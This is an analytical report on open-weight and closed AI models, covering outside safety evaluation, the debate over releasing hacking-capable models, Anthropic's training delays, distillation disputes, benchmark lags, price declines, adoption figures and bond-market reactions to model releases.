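Openness also allows outsiders to check a developer's work. Bostrom suspected that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about ability, since a model's lack of ability soon shows in use and its safety problems may not. If so, outside experts should be especially useful for safety. He allowed that a group could be so careful that outsiders would only dilute its efforts, but added that most groups will believe this of themselves.

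In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators such as METR access much like an employee's, and by November it had begun working with some. These evaluators can examine how Anthropic trains its models and whether it keeps its promises, which nobody could learn from the weights. But there are few of them, and they work inside the company with its permission, whereas anyone can study an open model without asking. A guest on Lambert's newsletter and podcast Interconnects called open weights an "insurance policy", though one that needs a lasting source of money.

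### Claude Mythos and the wait for an open equivalent

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. The announcement revived calls to restrict open models. People who wanted restrictions argued that someone would eventually release an open model as capable as Mythos, and that the world's software would not be ready. Many groups could then attack at once, and no developer could cut off their access.

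Lambert replied within days in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalled similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both of which had passed. He estimates that open models reproduce a closed model's abilities 6 to 18 months later. He considers this delay a blessing because people can observe each new ability in a few closed models before everyone has it.

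He also argued that downloading a model like Mythos would not be enough to use it. An attacker would also need software tools suited to the model and a lot of hardware. Lambert guessed that Mythos might have about 8 trillion weights and that running a model that size would take around 100 H100 chips, costing about $10,000 a day. The chip count is plausible, since 8 trillion weights at one byte each would fill the memory of 100 chips with 80 GB each.

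The past alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4 are weak evidence, because those models could do far less. Lambert is right that a cost of $10,000 a day would stop a teenager, but a criminal gang or a government could afford it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published less than four months later, fits on 20 such chips, which cost about $960 a day at $2 an hour each.

Lambert's stronger argument is that open weights would help defenders. While only Anthropic and its partners have a model like Mythos, everyone else has to trust one company's judgement about the security of essential systems. Organisations could fine-tune an open model of similar ability to find flaws in their own software, and researchers could use it to measure how serious the danger is. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might be able to make a virus quickly while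 a defence takes years. In cybersecurity, the outcome depends on how much software defenders can fix before an open model of similar ability appears, and some old equipment will never be fixed.

Lambert was unsure of his position. He accepted that the threat to computer systems was far more concrete than earlier fears, and that a model's hacking ability might one day make publishing it hard to justify. He also thought open models might keep up better in this field than in others, because programming skill can come largely from public code. He wanted people to measure hacking ability specifically, and he opposed a general ban because it would let another country become the centre of open AI.

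In a separate Interconnects article that spring, reproduced on podrocket.ai, Lambert wrote that he did not expect an open-weight model as capable as Mythos in 2026. In government tests that summer, K3 scored little more than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which was consistent with his prediction.

But three months later, in October, K3.1 Pro did much better than K3 on Artificial Analysis' index of hacking skills, so defenders could not rely on open models staying at K3's level. That index uses different tests from CAISI's, so the result doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview.

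### What a six-week delay can achieve

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. No incident caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work.

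Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled these measures. The first two columns of results come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model to produce the last column. All the figures are median delays.

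| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay is only 5% to 7% of the six weeks because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. By January its researchers will have found improvements that they can use in the postponed run, which makes up for most of the lost time. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, although researchers can still work with the previous one.

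These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. The two analyses also use the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Still, even his proposed law would gain far less time than that in the model.

Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait either. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini models' progress. If a competitor is less than six weeks behind Anthropic, the delay may change which company first builds a dangerous model without changing when one is built. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

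The delay can do more for security. Anthropic's weights stay closed only as long as nobody steals them, and a thief could publish them or hand them to a government. Amodei says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If six weeks of work prevents one theft, it will be worth much more than the 2 to 3 days. The delay may also slow some followers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less to steal.

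The delay could also set an example, as the Race to the Top requires. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. However, a company gives up much less by welcoming a proposal than by postponing a model.

Several critics want a much larger slowdown than Amodei proposes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and an attempt at an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small and that a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, keeping weights closed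 could not preserve a long enough lead.

### Where the savings from cheaper training go

One might expect developers to compete less fiercely for money and chips as training gets cheaper. Amodei argued the opposite in January 2025, when DeepSeek's low costs alarmed investors. A model's performance rises steadily with the money spent on training, and he illustrated this with invented figures. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. But the developer can also keep spending $10 million and solve more tasks:

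> Tasks solved = 20% + 20% × log₁₀(efficiency × spending in millions of dollars)
>
> 20% + 20% × log₁₀(2 × 10) = 46%

Amodei claims that companies put the savings entirely into better models because a more intelligent system is so valuable. To test this reasoning with the formula, suppose each extra percentage point is worth *v* million dollars to the company. It should keep spending until another million dollars buys only a million dollars' worth of improvement, which happens at a budget of about 8.7 × *v* million dollars. This budget does not depend on efficiency. If a point is worth $10 million, the company should spend $87 million both before and after the discovery, and it gets a better model the second time.

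On Amodei's illustrative curve, cheaper training leaves the budget unchanged if every point has the same value. The budget grows if later points are worth more, for example because a customer will pay much more for a model that can finish a whole project. It shrinks if the company has no use for a model above a certain level of performance.

Spending since then supports Amodei's view. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, yet Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023, though some of that money went to serving customers rather than training. Budgets also seem to have grown at companies known for low-cost training. By rough estimates, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about three times as much to pretrain as V3,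 and Moonshot's K3 cost seven times as much as K2.

These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because revenue and investment also rose and companies might have spent the extra money anyway. "Entirely" is also too strong, because developers use some of the savings to make cheaper models, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. But budgets have not shrunk, which was Amodei's central prediction.

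The formula also shows how much a leading lab gains by keeping a method secret. If a leader and a follower both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, each gains six points and the gap between them stays the same, but if the leader discovers the method and keeps it private, the gap widens by six points. Amodei expected American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's published methods that they did not already have, so Anthropic can benefit from DeepSeek's openness without sharing its own methods.

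### Distillation and the limits of keeping weights private

Other developers can train on the text a closed model produces for its customers. This practice, called distillation, can save them much of the cost of finding good solutions themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model may need many attempts at a difficult problem before it finds a good solution, and the developer pays for the failed attempts too. A stronger model can supply a good solution at once, and the weaker model learns to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did for V3.

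In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation in general a legitimate and widely used method, but objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional access rules. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

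If 16 million exchanges each contained 2,000 tokens of output, they would total roughly 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it could be very useful afterwards, when a developer needs good examples of programming or tool use. At $15 to $25 per million tokens, the text would cost between $480,000 and $800,000, which would be cheap compared with producing the same examples through experiments.

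Amodei's view of distillation hardened over 18 months. In January 2025 he took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. By July 2026 he was arguing that large-scale distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow, bringing it within a few months of the American frontier, though he did not think it could close the gap completely. That limit holds for pure imitation, but a developer can distil a model and then improve the copy with its own reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics and programming.

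Moonshot denies Kratsios's accusation that it distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Lambert thinks distillation helps open models keep up on benchmarks, but not necessarily by much. Zuckerberg defends the practice on principle. Moonshot and DeepSeek have also published original methods that other developers have adopted, which would be hard to explain if they merely copied American models.

A large number of exchanges is evidence that somebody used Claude heavily, but it doesn't measure how much a particular model improved as a result. A company might have used many of the answers for testing, or thrown them away. Resemblance between two models is also weak evidence, because text written by Claude is now all over the internet and can enter training data by accident. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare the same model trained with and without Claude's answers. Only the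 accused companies could readily do that for their own models, and published weights aren't enough for anyone else to do it.

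## What open releases have done to capability gaps, prices and adoption

By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are two to six months behind the best closed ones. Analysts measure this lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model on a set of tests, then counting the time between the two. Open developers catch up with closed labs partly through distillation and partly through their own research.

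### How long open models take to catch up

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. This test is lenient towards open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the simulated re-runs used to estimate error. When Epoch AI requires the open model to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

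Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September. It used METR's measurements of how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, a model can finish half the time. For closed models that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag in months converts into a ratio of task lengths:

> Closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can finish 12-hour tasks half the time, an open model 4.4 months behind should finish tasks of about seven hours equally often.

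According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), Hugging Face's autumn report (2026), published on 30 November, uses data from the research group AI World to put the lag at two to five months. Hugging Face and AI World both have ties to Nvidia, which gains when more people use open models. *The new engines of Open Source AI* (AI World, 2026) discloses that Nvidia supports AI World's research programme without editorial control, and *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion. Still, the range is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

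The testing company Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its main index, so it also publishes a Progress Index that puts old and new models on one scale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index to calculate the lag of several well-known models on the day their weights came out.

| Open model | Weights published | Days behind on that day |
|---|---|---|
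| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

An open model's lag grows by a day every day after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, with no better open model out. Release-day lags therefore tend to be lower than Epoch AI's average over all days.

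### Whether the gap has narrowed

Raschka's figures show no clear trend, and other analysts disagree about whether there is one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, scored every model on the same version of Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post discussed below, finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 was released, and has grown since.

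Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed lab jumps ahead with an advance, such as reasoning or reliable agents, and then other labs work out how it was done. They measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and concluded that the time halves with every era. Open models needed until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the era of agents, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 but six months to match GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5. Three eras are also very few for a trend. And because closed labs keep releasing better models, an open model that matches the first of an era may still be far behind the latest.

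Extending such trends is risky. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag of open models on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin did not believe this, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. When 3 December came, Raschka found the best open model three months behind. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures carries the same risk. Mozilla estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, and if that rate and the closed models' rate both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

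Open models have stayed within a few months of closed ones on public tests since 2024, while both have improved greatly. It is less clear whether that lag is growing or shrinking.

### Why benchmarks may understate the gap

Developers can train on public tests, or on exercises that closely resemble them, and open developers may do so more than closed ones. *How far behind are open models* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did much worse against American models on a private test than on most public ones.

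Closed labs also have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they assume a delay of 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. Adding 114 days would more than double Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag as of 3 December. But open developers also hold models back before release, so the correct adjustment is the difference between the two delays, which is probably less than 114 days.

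Two models with different capabilities can get similar results on an old test because both are close to the maximum score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. Terminal-Bench's developers adjusted the tasks in a newer science version to challenge the latest models, and there K3 solved 7.1% and Sol 22.4%. K3 ran in Anthropic's coding tool and Sol in OpenAI's own, which may have helped Sol.

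### What the average hides

Open models are almost level with closed ones at some kinds of work and far behind at others, according to comparisons from Mozilla, Hugging Face and Terminal-Bench. However, most of Mozilla's scores for K3 come from tests that vendors ran themselves.

| Work | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 69% | Claude Fable 5, 70% |
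| Real software requests (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 |
| Finding several facts hidden in a million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science 0.1) | GLM-5.3, 8.1% | Claude Opus 5, 30.0% |

K3 even came first in a public vote on code for websites. But in expert-graded professional work it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed this gap, since it came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on a similar test in Amazon's December comparison. Weakness on long documents may be harder to fix. DeepSeek designed V4 to process a million tokens efficiently, but the table suggests that it misses much of what they contain.

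Open models still trail closed models on science tasks, even as scores have risen. In Hugging Face's autumn report, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the science tasks and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 13%, while most open models solved less than 10%. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better in Amazon's comparison, but its score was only about half that of the best closed model.

Open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking skill matters most for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months. Defenders thus have perhaps half a year to prepare after a closed model first gains a new hacking ability before an open model has it too.

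A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. On Epoch AI's test of understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. If progress was even, seven months amounts to about 36 percentage points.

### How far prices have fallen

Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* cites figures from an earlier edition, which show a fall from $20 per million tokens to $0.40 over the three years to 2026. But DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August 2026. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model, although Z.ai had already raised its prices early that year.

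Open models are also much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that put the discount at 70% to 90%. Price lists can exaggerate the discount, because one model may need more tokens than another for the same job. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 costs $50, a discount of 91%. Hugging Face's report compares the cost of whole tasks on DeepSWE, where GLM-5.3 averaged $3.99 and Fable 5 $13.41, a discount of 70%. The two discounts are not strictly comparable, because GLM-5.3 is a newer model with its own price, but customers pay for the whole task. The discount was smaller for the most capable models. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 40% less.

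### How much of the fall is due to open release

Open release is only one reason for falling prices. Artificial Analysis, in its review of 2025, linked the falling cost of each level of ability to competition, and progress in general to mixture-of-experts designs, reinforcement learning and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, among other things. It did not divide the credit. The possible causes multiply:

> Price per token = computation per token × cost of computation × markup

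Suppose that better designs cut the computation needed to a fifth, better chips and software cut the cost of each operation to a quarter, and competition cut the markup to a third. The price would fall 60-fold (5 × 4 × 3). If open release contributed only the cut in markup, crediting it with the whole fall would overstate its effect by a factor of 20.

Even with the real numbers, one could not simply attribute the markup to open release and the rest to technology, because closed labs also compete with each other and DeepSeek's published methods have reduced the computation that other developers' models need. Three comparisons would help separate these effects.

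The simplest way to study price declines is to track the price of one open model for years after its release. Its weights and design do not change, so any drop must come from cheaper chips, better serving software or competition among hosts.

One way to separate the effect of a release on price from that of cheaper chips would be to study models that a developer sold before publishing the weights. Moonshot sold K3 for 11 days beforehand and K3.1 Pro for 12, and Mistral offered Large 4 for 23. Chips hardly get cheaper in that time, so a sudden fall in price when the weights came out would probably be due to the release. K3's price showed little sign of such a fall, but the result might differ for a model without K3's revenue-sharing terms.

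A researcher could estimate how open releases affect closed labs' prices by comparing closed models that suddenly face an open rival of equal quality with closed models that do not. Both groups benefit from cheaper chips, so if prices fall more in the first group, competition is the likely reason. The Chinese price war of May 2024 suggests such an effect, because DeepSeek's competitors started cutting prices within days, far too quickly for new chips or designs to be the cause.

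### Who uses open models

The most detailed public figures on use come from the marketplace OpenRouter. MIT Sloan describes a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue of its traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens and took nearly 96% of the revenue. Per token, then, customers paid about six times as much for closed models:

> (96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 6

Mozilla estimated that by July 2026 open models accounted for about a third of use but still only 4% of revenue. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter were open, seven of them Chinese, and DeepSeek replaced Google as the company with the most requests. Gillin reports that open models' share of tokens at Vercel, which runs a similar service, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

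These services are a poor sample of the whole market. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the world's spending on inference, and Nagle notes that it attracts people who want to switch between models and so are more willing to try open ones. The figures omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who use ChatGPT, but also companies that run open models on their own machines. They are better evidence that open models are gaining among developers who compare models than of open models' share of all use.

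Download counts are almost no guide to the use of large models like Kimi K3, because most people use them through a host. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports from Hugging Face's summer survey that, where the size is known, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads and models with over 100 billion for 1%. Hugging Face also counts more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, well below Alibaba's figure of over 300,000, perhaps because Alibaba includes other sites.

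Open models have a stronger position in research. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Among the developers in Mozilla's survey, half used both kinds, 29% only open models and 21% only closed ones. Many companies also seem to be dividing their work between open and closed models. Dhruv Amin, who runs an app-building company, told Gillin that using a frontier model for routine work is wasteful.

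### What bond markets did around releases

Björkegren looked for effects of open release in the bond market. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields (investors' annual returns) on long-term American government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

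The study follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Since these periods overlap, it estimates the effects of all the releases together:

> Change in yield on a day = normal trend + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + other news

Each day's effect depends on how many days before or after the release it falls. The daily effects add up to the total change over the period. The table shows the results for 30-year bonds in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

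| Type of bond | Around closed releases | Around open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government bonds | down 13 to 18 | up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | down 7 to 10 | up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the rise around open releases and the fall around closed ones roughly cancelled out. Corporate bonds behaved much like ordinary government bonds. The contrast between open and closed releases held when the study left out individual releases or compared the real dates with random ones. Neither a model's ability, nor its distance from the frontier, nor whether an open model was Chinese explained the pattern. The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall, and in several checks the rise was hard to tell from the normal trend.

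One possible explanation is that investors think open models make either great abundance or catastrophe more likely. In theory, expecting either one raises yields because it makes saving less worthwhile. Investors may also expect many more companies to borrow in order to build on models they can download. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations.

It is also quite possible that the releases did not cause the movements. The method assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves yields. With 47 releases and 31 days around each, a typical trading day in the sample falls within about two of these periods, which makes it hard to separate the releases from one another, let alone from inflation reports and central bank decisions. The implied effects are also too large to be easily believed for a period of under three years. If each closed release had permanently lowered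 30-year yields by 13 to 18 basis points, the 24 of them would have lowered yields by 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points, when long-term yields averaged about 4.25%. Open releases would have had to push them back up by 2.5 to 3.5 points.

The study's results for share prices are more directly relevant to competition. In 2023 and 2024, shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and some disappeared or reversed over the full period. The study could not include OpenAI and Anthropic in this comparison because they had no publicly traded shares. Its sample ends before the open models of 2026 and leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai.

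### Whether closed labs lost money or cut prices in 2026

Closed labs did not visibly lose revenue as open models caught up. Anthropic earned about $4.5 billion in 2025, and by August 2026 its annualized revenue was more than $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A closed lab can also lose market share without losing customers. When DeepSeek overtook Google on OpenRouter, requests to Google's models had tripled in a year, while requests to DeepSeek's had grown more than twelvefold.

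That growth does not rule out lost sales, because Anthropic might have grown faster without open rivals. The OpenRouter figures from 2025 give a rough upper limit on the loss. If customers had bought every open-model token from a closed lab instead, at the average closed price, closed labs' revenue on OpenRouter would have been 25% higher. The real loss must have been much smaller, since few people would buy as many tokens at six times the price. At the one-third share that Mozilla reported in 2026, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 50%.

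The evidence on prices is mixed. Prices rose at the top of the market, where Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, about twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, although Fable is also the better model. Lower down, Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most closed rivals, but Meta's model was also closed at the time, so open release was not necessarily the reason. Cloutier and colleagues also mention that labs were resetting customers' usage limits, which gives subscribers more for the same money without changing list prices. They link this to competition that now extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

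Cloutier and colleagues take seriously the worry that cheap open models will destroy closed labs' profit margins, but they think those labs' outlook is better than it seems. Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests, but their firm still prefers Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it. This suggests that open models put the most pressure on prices for routine work, where customers can easily check that a cheaper model does the job. Measuring that pressure would require data on what individual companies paid, including discounts, before and after a good open alternative appeared.
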